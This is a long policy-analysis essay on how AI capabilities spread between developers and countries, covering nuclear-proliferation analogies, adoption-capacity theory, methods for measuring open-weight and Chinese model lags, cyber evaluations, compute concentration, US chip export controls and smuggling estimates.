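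*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a proposal called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals' ability to attack each other's critical AI infrastructure deters them from seeking dominance. The attacker would need to know when to act. American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, but an essay from the Modern War Institute, at the US military academy, expresses doubt that anything comparable would reveal a rival's first superintelligent system. If that doubt is justified, governments will often react to what they imagine a rival has, so analysts should record those beliefs as well as the rival's real progress.

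### Adoption-capacity theory as a rival explanation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it requires and how much an organisation must change to use it. This explanation is neither purely supply-side nor purely demand-side. Nuclear weapons are very expensive but require relatively little reorganisation. Aircraft carriers require a lot of both, so most navies prefer to counter them with submarines and anti-ship missiles. Suicide bombing is cheap but requires a lot of organisational change, which Horowitz uses to explain why al-Qaeda adopted it and older, successful groups such as the Provisional IRA did not.

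Money belongs on the supply side. Organisational change is harder to place, because an organisation may want the results of an innovation and be able to afford it, yet resist the changes it requires. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its navy was devoted to battleships and at first used carriers mainly to launch spotter planes for the battleships. The American and Japanese navies were less invested in battleships and used carriers as floating airfields.

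Horowitz applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). Project Maven, an American programme to analyse drone video automatically, was fairly easy to adopt because it threatened no prestigious military career. The US military did not fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on aircraft carriers by itself. The Navy instead chose a refuelling drone to support piloted aircraft.

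The theory predicts that many armed forces will have AI models well before they use them effectively, and that the leading military may adapt more slowly than a challenger. Lifting a chip control would do little for an army that refuses to reorganise. Horowitz also expects commercial technology to spread faster than purely military technology. He left open which of the two would matter more, because software for directing a battle may have no civilian equivalent. He was writing about single-task systems, and today's general-purpose models probably make commercial technology more important.

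The theory's weak point is measuring an organisation's flexibility. Horowitz used the age of terrorist groups, but critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF argued that size would be a better measure. Horowitz concedes a related problem with explanations based on military culture, that nobody may know whether an organisation can adopt something until it has tried. Still, the theory helps explain what happens after a capability arrives, which the other explanations largely ignore.

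### Differences that change the predictions

Copying a model costs almost nothing, which changes the predicted order and speed of its spread. France had to build a reactor for Israel, but a developer that publishes weights supplies everyone on the same day. Models should therefore spread in steps, with rich and poor recipients getting them at the same time after each release. Fewer recipients should abstain than in the nuclear case. But Leicht's *Cut Off* points out that serving a frontier model takes huge amounts of compute, so more access for one group of users leaves less for others. Weights may therefore spread widely while large-scale use still depends on chips.

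Kroenig expected governments to help states with which they shared an enemy, but the main suppliers of frontier AI are firms, which are more likely to favor large markets. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* describes American AI laboratories as private firms whose growth depends on worldwide adoption, and Washington's control over them as indirect and incomplete. Alliances should matter mainly when a government intervenes, as it did in June 2026, when the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the company suspended access for all customers because complying selectively would have been difficult.

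Demand for AI is largely commercial too, so military threats should predict its spread much less well than they predict the spread of nuclear weapons. Horowitz expects AI to appeal to rich countries with small populations or expensive labour, such as Australia and Canada, whose armed forces struggle to recruit. He compares it to the railways, which armies used but commercial freight helped to pay for. Dense rail networks therefore spread around the world, and no country could easily keep an advantage. A demand-side study of AI has to measure expected profits and labour shortages as well as fear of military threats. It should look for countries that abstain from costly projects, such as training a national model, because almost everyone has some use for a cheap AI service.

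The predicted effect of a control depends on whether any input to AI is as excludable as enriched uranium, meaning that its holders can keep it from others. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn say in AI Frontiers that none is. Chips come closest, since Taiwan's TSMC dominates production of the most advanced ones and relies on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have moved restricted chips into China, and controls give Chinese firms a reason to develop their own. States will also need fewer of the best chips if open models slightly behind the frontier are good enough for most business and military work. On this view, a control delays the spread of capabilities but also encourages substitutes. Klyman and Piliero are more hopeful about chips, noting that the United States and China hold over two-thirds of the world's supply of the computing power needed to build AI models. The two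 articles disagree mostly about how long this advantage will last.

Secrecy may delay the spread of capabilities even less. If leading laboratories stopped publishing and leaking their methods, outsiders would still have the open-source community's knowledge, which *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) estimates is perhaps several months behind the frontier.

The cost of reaching a fixed level of AI capability falls quickly, while the cost of building the next leading model has been rising. Capabilities can therefore spread fast even as fewer actors keep up with the leaders. Horowitz and Kahn add that even a crude nuclear weapon changes a state's position at once, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. Rivals then have no obvious moment when they must strike, so the strategic-interaction explanation should predict fewer preventive attacks than in the nuclear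 case and a more continuous contest over chips, talent and access. A sudden leap to superintelligence could bring back the all-or-nothing stakes of the nuclear case.

### Whether the nuclear comparison misleads

Horowitz and Kahn conclude from these differences that the nuclear framework is the wrong one. They describe the non-proliferation system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody can get without them. They would rather build on standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also calls traditional arms control ill-suited to AI with general human-level abilities.

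Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many uses of the comparison do not require the technologies to be alike. Nuclear scholarship provides warnings and concepts for describing competition between states. Learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful.

The two positions are compatible. Horowitz and Kahn object to copying the institutions, but their argument depends on what suppliers can withhold and how buyers would respond, which is the same causal question. Hatz's defence justifies borrowing that question and the concepts, but gives no reason to expect alliances or outside help to have effects of the same size in AI. Estimating those effects requires evidence about AI.

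### Common errors

One error is to assume that every actor able to develop a technology wants to do so. Miller recalls that the American regulator Victor Gilinsky warned that nuclear energy offered the "quickest, cheapest, and least risky route" to the bomb, although few energy programmes led to weapons. Counting every buyer of AI chips as a future frontier developer is the same mistake, since many buyers only want to run existing models.

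A government's acquisition of a capability is weak evidence of its motive, and Sagan criticised nuclear scholars for inferring one from the other. With AI, the evidence is weaker still when the model was free. Leaders' own accounts are a poor check because leaders have an interest in claiming that they served the nation. Researchers should look for evidence of motive from before the acquisition, such as budgets and internal debates, and look for the same evidence in governments that acquired nothing.

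Analysts also confuse using a model with being able to train one. A country can have millions of chatbot users but no company that can build the model they use. When Anthropic's customers lost access to two models in June 2026, the suspension did not affect anyone's ability to train a model.

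## Measuring how far and how fast capabilities have spread

To measure how fast AI capabilities spread, an analyst has to find the capability lag, which is the time between one group first reaching a level of capability and other groups reaching it. Most published estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, or Chinese models with American ones. Most of the 2026 estimates fall between two and seven months, but they use different tests and different rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

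### Calculating a lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a simple example of how to measure an open-weight model's lag behind closed models. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time. Its lag at release was 64 days, counted from the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the first publicly available closed model to score that high.

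By 3 December nobody had published a better open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Such a lag grows by a day each day until the followers release something better, and then it drops. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. Raschka also gives release-day lags for some earlier models, which show no steady trend: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in mid-2026.

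All of them are backward-looking lags, which measure how long ago the frontier stood where the followers stand now. In symbols, let F(t) be the best score at the frontier by date t, and G(t) the best score among the followers. Then

backward-looking lag = t − s, where s is the first date with F(s) ≥ G(t)

forward-looking lag = u − t, where u is the first date with G(u) ≥ F(t)

The forward-looking lag is how long the followers will take to reach today's frontier, so it is a forecast until they get there. It can differ a lot from the backward-looking lag. If the followers are D points behind, and the frontier rises by g points a year and the followers by h, the backward-looking lag is D/g years and the forward-looking lag is D/h years. Followers that improve more slowly than the frontier will therefore take longer to reach today's frontier than the backward-looking lag suggests.

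In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated that the backward-looking lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months in July 2026, when Kimi K3 was the best Chinese model. But the trend suggested that Chinese models would need 11 months (with a plausible range of about nine to 14) to match Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had announced in April.

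That forecast now looks too long. By November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on Raschka's index, and scaling01 had rated Fable 5 only one point below Mythos Preview. This suggests catching up took about seven months, although the two analysts used different indexes.

*Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) shows the opposite danger. In June, Dborin projected that a shrinking lag on another scale, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Raschka's figure for that day was 93 days. The forecast did better on the index it was made for, where Willison reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53. Dborin had not taken the forecast very seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks (standard tests) had stayed flat at just under five months.

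### Open against closed, and China against the United States

The longest series come from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A single benchmark can't cover several years, since early models fail nearly all of a hard one and recent models pass nearly all of an easy one. The ECI instead estimates one capability number, C, for each model from whichever benchmarks it has taken. The method treats a model's score on a benchmark as roughly

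score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d)))

where d is the benchmark's difficulty, meaning the capability at which a model scores 50 per cent, and a is how steeply scores rise around that point. A computer then finds the values that best fit all the results together. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150 on this scale, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores 158.

In October 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been behind by an average of three months, or about seven ECI points, since January 2023. Its May 2026 update found an average gap of four months and eight points since January 2026. This is weak evidence that open-weight models were falling further behind, because the first average covers almost three years and the second only five months.

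For the May figure, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model on each day and found the latest date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. The researchers recalculated the scores many times from random redraws of the benchmark results, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. This rule favours open-weight models. When the researchers instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

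The two rules can give different results, as with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026. It scored 151.6, with a plausible range of 148 to 159, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5, with a range of 151 to 161. Kimi K2.6 had not caught up with Gemini 3 Pro under the stricter rule, but it probably had under the generous one because the ranges overlap so much.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared the best Chinese model on each day with earlier American models, treating scores within one point as equal. Every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, and the lag ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The analysis includes models only up to December 2025, so it omits the strong Chinese releases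 of 2026.

Although nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, China was seven months behind while open-weight models were only three months behind. The stricter rule for catching up probably explains part of the difference. The open-weight series also includes American and European models, such as Meta's Llama, which at times were ahead of the Chinese ones.

### Cyber capabilities

General indexes can hide large differences between fields, and hacking is the field evaluators have examined most closely. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

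The first test consisted of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen were suitable for a technically minded person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and eight for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, two closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

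In the second test, the models had to attack a simulated company network by themselves. This took 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a frontier model in hacking even when it was new.

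AISI concluded from the two tests that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months in its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025. The institute regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than tasks. It also couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The network had no active defenders, so the test doesn't show how the models would do against a well-guarded company.

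The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek did worse on the network, so the costs on the narrow tasks are a fairer comparison. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM cost $6.12. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 and DeepSeek cost $0.28. A hacking capability can therefore become affordable to many more people when it reaches open-weight models.

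None of this shows how long open-weight models will take to match the newest closed ones. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and GLM-5.2 was comparable only to models from before those jumps. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

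The next estimate of the lag was a little longer. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The result comes from a version of the ECI that Epoch AI built from about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Because the tests were different, the result does not show that the lag had grown since July. Six to seven months before October is around the time of the April jump, and the estimate is too rough to show whether GLM-5.3 had matched that jump.

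A model that is months behind the frontier can still be dangerous. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 took Firefox security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working exploits for six releases of the browser. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim.

### Why the estimates differ

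| Source | What it compares | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight and closed models | ECI, average since 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese and American models | ECI, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | ECI, average since January 2026 | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
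| AISI, July 2026 | Two open-weight models and closed models | Narrow cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models | ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models | About fifteen cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
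| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Ergo and closed models | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 177 days |

The choice of test affects the measured lag most. The two rows for Kimi K3 describe the same model in the same month, but one lag is about three times the other. According to scaling01, 58 per cent of the Intelligence Index consists of short coding problems and agent tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions, and Kimi K3 was good at coding. It scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, in advanced mathematics. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

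Two indexes can differ by months on when open-weight models caught up with the same model. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. By Raschka's count, the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B matched it 71 days later, in July. In an average of four benchmarks compiled by the research firm SemiAnalysis, no open-weight model matched it until DeepSeek V3 in December, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

Long tasks can also give a different answer from short ones, as the AISI study found. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the evaluation group METR, which measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight ones. A ratio like this converts into a lag through the time T in which the closed models' task length doubles:

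lag = T × log₂(ratio)

With Mozilla's doubling time of 5.5 months, this is a lag of 4.4 months. If the closed models' task length doubled every four months, the same ratio would mean a lag of 3.2 months. The lag in months can therefore shrink when closed models improve faster, even if the capability gap stays the same.

Developers also train for the tests. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions outsiders can't see. It thinks this is probably because open-weight developers work harder to raise their scores on public benchmarks. If so, public benchmarks make the lag between closed and open-weight models look shorter than it is. Developers' own results need even more caution. Moonshot published Kimi K3's results on 35 benchmarks, and the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested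 vision or agent tasks, and none tested hacking, biology or chemistry.

Lags are also hard to measure because progress comes in steps. A new open-weight model usually scores somewhere between two closed ones, so the frontier was never at exactly its level. Counting from the better closed model makes the lag too short, and counting from the worse one makes it too long, so scaling01 reports a range. These steps also make the size of the gap depend on when it is measured. Mozilla found a gap of five ECI points on 1 September 2026, compared with Epoch's average of eight, and says that the gap resets with every round of releases.

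Laboratories also have models that nobody outside can test. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, according to scaling01. Counting from the internal date instead of the announcement would add six weeks to the lag behind that model. The error from counting from the announcement probably varies, because companies hold models back for different lengths of time, so a delay at the leading companies can look like progress by the followers. Other errors make the lag look too long. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

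### Spread to ordinary hardware

The largest open-weight models don't run on a home computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, which usually loses some accuracy, the model would take up 1.4 terabytes. The best consumer graphics cards have about 32 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill more than 40 of them.

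Capabilities reach ordinary hardware later, through smaller models. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. Epoch AI's later scores suggest that this still held in early 2026. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, scored 144.9 on the ECI in February 2026, a level OpenAI's o3 had passed ten months earlier. At half a byte per parameter, a model of that size needs about 18 gigabytes of memory, which fits on one card.

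The delay before a capability reaches home computers is therefore roughly two to three times Epoch's average delay for the best open-weight models. This delay matters most for private individuals and small groups, who may want to run a model without a cloud provider knowing. Companies and governments can rent or buy larger machines and use the bigger models months earlier.

### What a lag leaves out

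A lag measures when a capability became available and doesn't show who could have trained the model. The comparison of China with the United States comes closer to measuring who can train one, because it groups models by the developer's country. But it doesn't show whether the developer relied on foreign chips or on another model's outputs.

The American figures show that an open-weight lag can badly misrepresent ability. In December 2026, Amazon's Ergo was about three months further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though the frontier model was American. American companies could train better models than Ergo but kept those models closed, so the lag reflects what companies were willing to publish.

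Lags don't measure adoption either. A model's lag is the same whether it has millions of users or hardly any. To measure adoption, researchers would need data on downloads, customers and the computers that run the model.

An analyst also cannot tell from the lag why a capability spread. A follower could come within four months of the frontier through more chips, better engineers, distillation from a stronger model, or the backing of a government determined to catch up whatever the expense. The lag can also shrink without followers doing anything unusual. scaling01 suspects that this was partly the case in mid-2026, when American laboratories seemed to be holding back their strongest models because of legal uncertainty.

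## Testing access to compute

The strongest supply-side claim about AI is that access to chips determines which developers reach the frontier. If so, the developers with the most compute should reach each new capability first, and denying a country chips should make its developers fall further behind. The first prediction fits the record well. The second is much harder to check, because some restricted chips have got past American controls and nobody knows how Chinese developers would have done without the controls.

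### How falling costs help both leaders and followers

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a simple model of how capabilities spread as training gets cheaper. A developer spends a sum of money, i, on training. The price of hardware determines how many calculations the money buys, and the quality of the algorithms determines how good a model those calculations produce. In symbols,

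p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

where p is the model's performance, fₕ converts money into calculations, and fₐ converts calculations into performance.

Over time, a dollar buys more computing power, and reaching a given level of performance takes less of it. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. The number of calculations needed to recognise images at a fixed accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

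These improvements have an "access effect", in which a given level of performance gets cheaper and more developers can afford it. Training a program to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They also have a "performance effect", in which the same budget buys a better model. The largest spenders benefit from this too, so by the time a smaller developer reaches the old frontier, the leader usually has a more capable model.

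Together, the two rates halve the cost of a given level of performance about every six and a half months. Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on each model and a follower spends $100 million. The table shows how much effective compute each gets, where one unit is the amount the follower's $100 million buys at the start.

| Month | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 22 | 100 | 10 |
| 44 | 1,000 | 100 |

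After 22 months the follower can train the model that the leader trained at the start, but by then the leader can train one with ten times as much effective compute. The lag stays at 22 months as long as the spending ratio stays the same. It equals T × log₂ R, the same formula as for the delay that a control causes, where T is still the time the cost takes to halve and R is the ratio of the leader's spending to the follower's.

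The gap between a leader and its followers can also widen. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. A follower whose budget grows more slowly than that falls further behind, especially if the leader keeps its best algorithms secret. But followers catch up on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute gives a leader almost no advantage on that task.

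The basic model assumes that developers have only the AI models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that published weights, paid access and theft all break this assumption.

### Where the compute is

In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg adds up estimates for the models in an Epoch AI database and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American lead in compute fits the order in which capabilities have appeared, with American models first.

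The gap between companies can be larger. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). OpenAI spent even more. The comparison leaves out Alibaba and ByteDance, which are much larger, so it probably overstates the gap between the best-funded developers in each country.

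Chinese chipmakers are unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

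DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2026 that China was six to 18 months behind the US in AI, mainly because it lacked compute rather than talent (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). His opinion carries some weight because DeepSeek is famous for managing with little compute.

But companies buy or rent their compute, so a gap in spending partly reflects how much each company and its investors want a frontier model. Kroenig's estimates for nuclear assistance had the same problem, because the supply of assistance followed demand for it.

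Owning chips is not enough to produce a frontier model either. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute. Oracle mostly rents its share to others and has no frontier model, while Anthropic, which is not one of the five, has one of the best. An American company with enough money can usually rent chips, but a Chinese company with enough money may still be unable to get them legally, so China is the better test of the supply-side explanation.

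### Why the lag is shorter than the spending gap suggests

The model of Pilz and colleagues predicts that a tenfold gap in compute leads to a lag of about 22 months, but Chinese models were about seven months behind on average from 2023 to 2025. For the same formula to give seven months, the cost of a given capability would have to halve about every two months.

Costs may fall faster for language models than the older figures suggest. The best Chinese models may also have had more compute than a comparison of company budgets suggests, but that explanation does not fit DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1. R1 followed o1 within months, and Epoch AI estimates that it took about a tenth of the training compute, although the figure for o1 is speculative. Followers can also save compute by learning from the leader's methods or by distillation.

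The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports an even starker contrast. American private investment in AI was 23 times China's ($285.9 billion against $12.4 billion), yet the best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead. Private investment is a poor measure of access to compute because it leaves out government money and pays for much besides chips. Test scores are also a poor measure of the gap in capabilities, since a small difference can represent months of progress.

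The most famous evidence against the compute claim is DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. According to its technical report, the final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour) on Nvidia's H800 chips. Nvidia made the H800 for China to comply with the first export controls. It was a version of the H100, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, with slower connections between chips. At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the run would cost about $5.6 million, and 2,000 chips could finish it in 58 days.

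The access effect, the ordinary fall in costs over time, explains most of the difference between GPT-4's cost and V3's $5.6 million. If GPT-4 cost $100 million and costs halved every six and a half months, matching it would have cost about $11 million when V3 came out 21 months later. DeepSeek did better than this trend, since V3 cost about half as much and was stronger than the original GPT-4.

The cost of a final training run also leaves out most of what a developer needs, so a company that could afford only V3's final run could not have developed V3. The figure excludes the experiments that settled the design, any failed runs, salaries, and the later training that turned V3 into R1. Experiments are the largest omission. Epoch AI finds that they account for most compute spending at AI companies, and that even MiniMax and Zhipu, which can learn from the leaders, spend much more on them than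 on final runs.

A chip shortage gives engineers a reason to look for better algorithms, which can replace some chips. But some algorithms help most at a large scale. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, brings larger efficiency gains in larger training runs, so developers with the most compute benefit most. Researchers also need a lot of compute to test whether an idea that works in a small model also works in a large one. Epoch AI thinks this helps explain why OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, reasoning models and scaling laws (formulas that predict how performance improves with compute). In its essay, Epoch AI concludes that developers probably cannot make up for having ten times less compute, but concedes that the evidence is limited.

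### American chip controls since 2022

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports to China of all advanced chips above set technical limits |
| October 2023 | It tightens the limits and covers more chips |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and controls some model weights |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell China the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with the earlier rules |
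| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | The United States lifts the H20 restriction, and China then restricts imports of the chip |
| Early 2026 | Exporters can get licences for some chips just below the frontier |
| November 2026 | Exporters need a licence to supply overseas data centres that provide Chinese companies with large amounts of compute |

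The controls have not tightened steadily. To get licences in early 2026, exporters had to certify that their sales would not materially delay American orders and that total shipments to China would not exceed half of equivalent American shipments, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more compute than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Beijing, however, discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips.

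Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent advanced chips legally in data centres abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of compute to companies based in China or their foreign subsidiaries. The limit is equivalent to roughly 750 H100s. Data centres that share their work over a network count as one. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

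The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the aim is to make the treatment of remote access consistent with existing controls on physical shipments.

### How much compute got past the controls

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100.) The 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI compute.

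Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. For the first, the researchers used indictments and press reports to count chips that had left legal supply chains. They adjusted the total, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. For the second, they multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each was likely to sell, which gave about 700,000. The largest uncertainty in the first estimate is the share of smuggling that is detected. The researchers assumed about 25 per cent, partly from evidence on tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for a range of 10 to 80 per cent.

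The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. These figures are broadly consistent with Epoch AI's, but the three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI based its grey-market estimate on the CNAS method. Customs data provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers this difference consistent with large-scale smuggling.

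Overseas rental may be larger still, and the estimates are even rougher. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because American cloud providers do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply that China had about two million at the end of 2025, so even the low estimate would add about a third. Rental mattered to at least one leading model, Kimi K3. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to its development.

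### Forecasts of a longer lag

In late November 2026, several news reports suggested that Chinese developers were about to fall further behind. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that the lag could reach nine months, and the headline listed export controls first among the causes.

The number appears to come from DeepSeek. According to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), the company's researchers estimated in October that their lag could grow from about three to six months to nine months if they could no longer distil American models at all. Because the forecast concerns distillation, it provides little evidence about chips. It is also second-hand, and The News International does not explain how it learned of an internal estimate.

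The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) has more direct evidence about compute, though from anonymous sources. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. Z.ai had already missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. The new chip rule could delay that model into 2027.

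A longer interval between releases also lengthens the average lag. The newest model is three months old on average if releases come every six months, and six months old if they come every 12 months. Moonshot's average lag would grow by about three months, even if each new model were as close to the frontier on its release day as before. This is still a prediction, since the rule had been in force for only a week when the report appeared.

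### The lag without controls

To judge the controls, an analyst needs to know how far behind Chinese developers would have been without them, and the evidence is consistent with two very different answers.

If a tenfold compute gap caused the whole seven-month lag and nothing offset it, each doubling of Chinese compute would have shortened the lag by about two months. But if the gap would have caused a 22-month lag on its own, as in the model of Pilz and colleagues, and Chinese developers made up 15 of those months by learning from American models and methods, a single doubling would have shortened the lag by six and a half months, almost eliminating it. Both scenarios are consistent with the observed seven-month lag.

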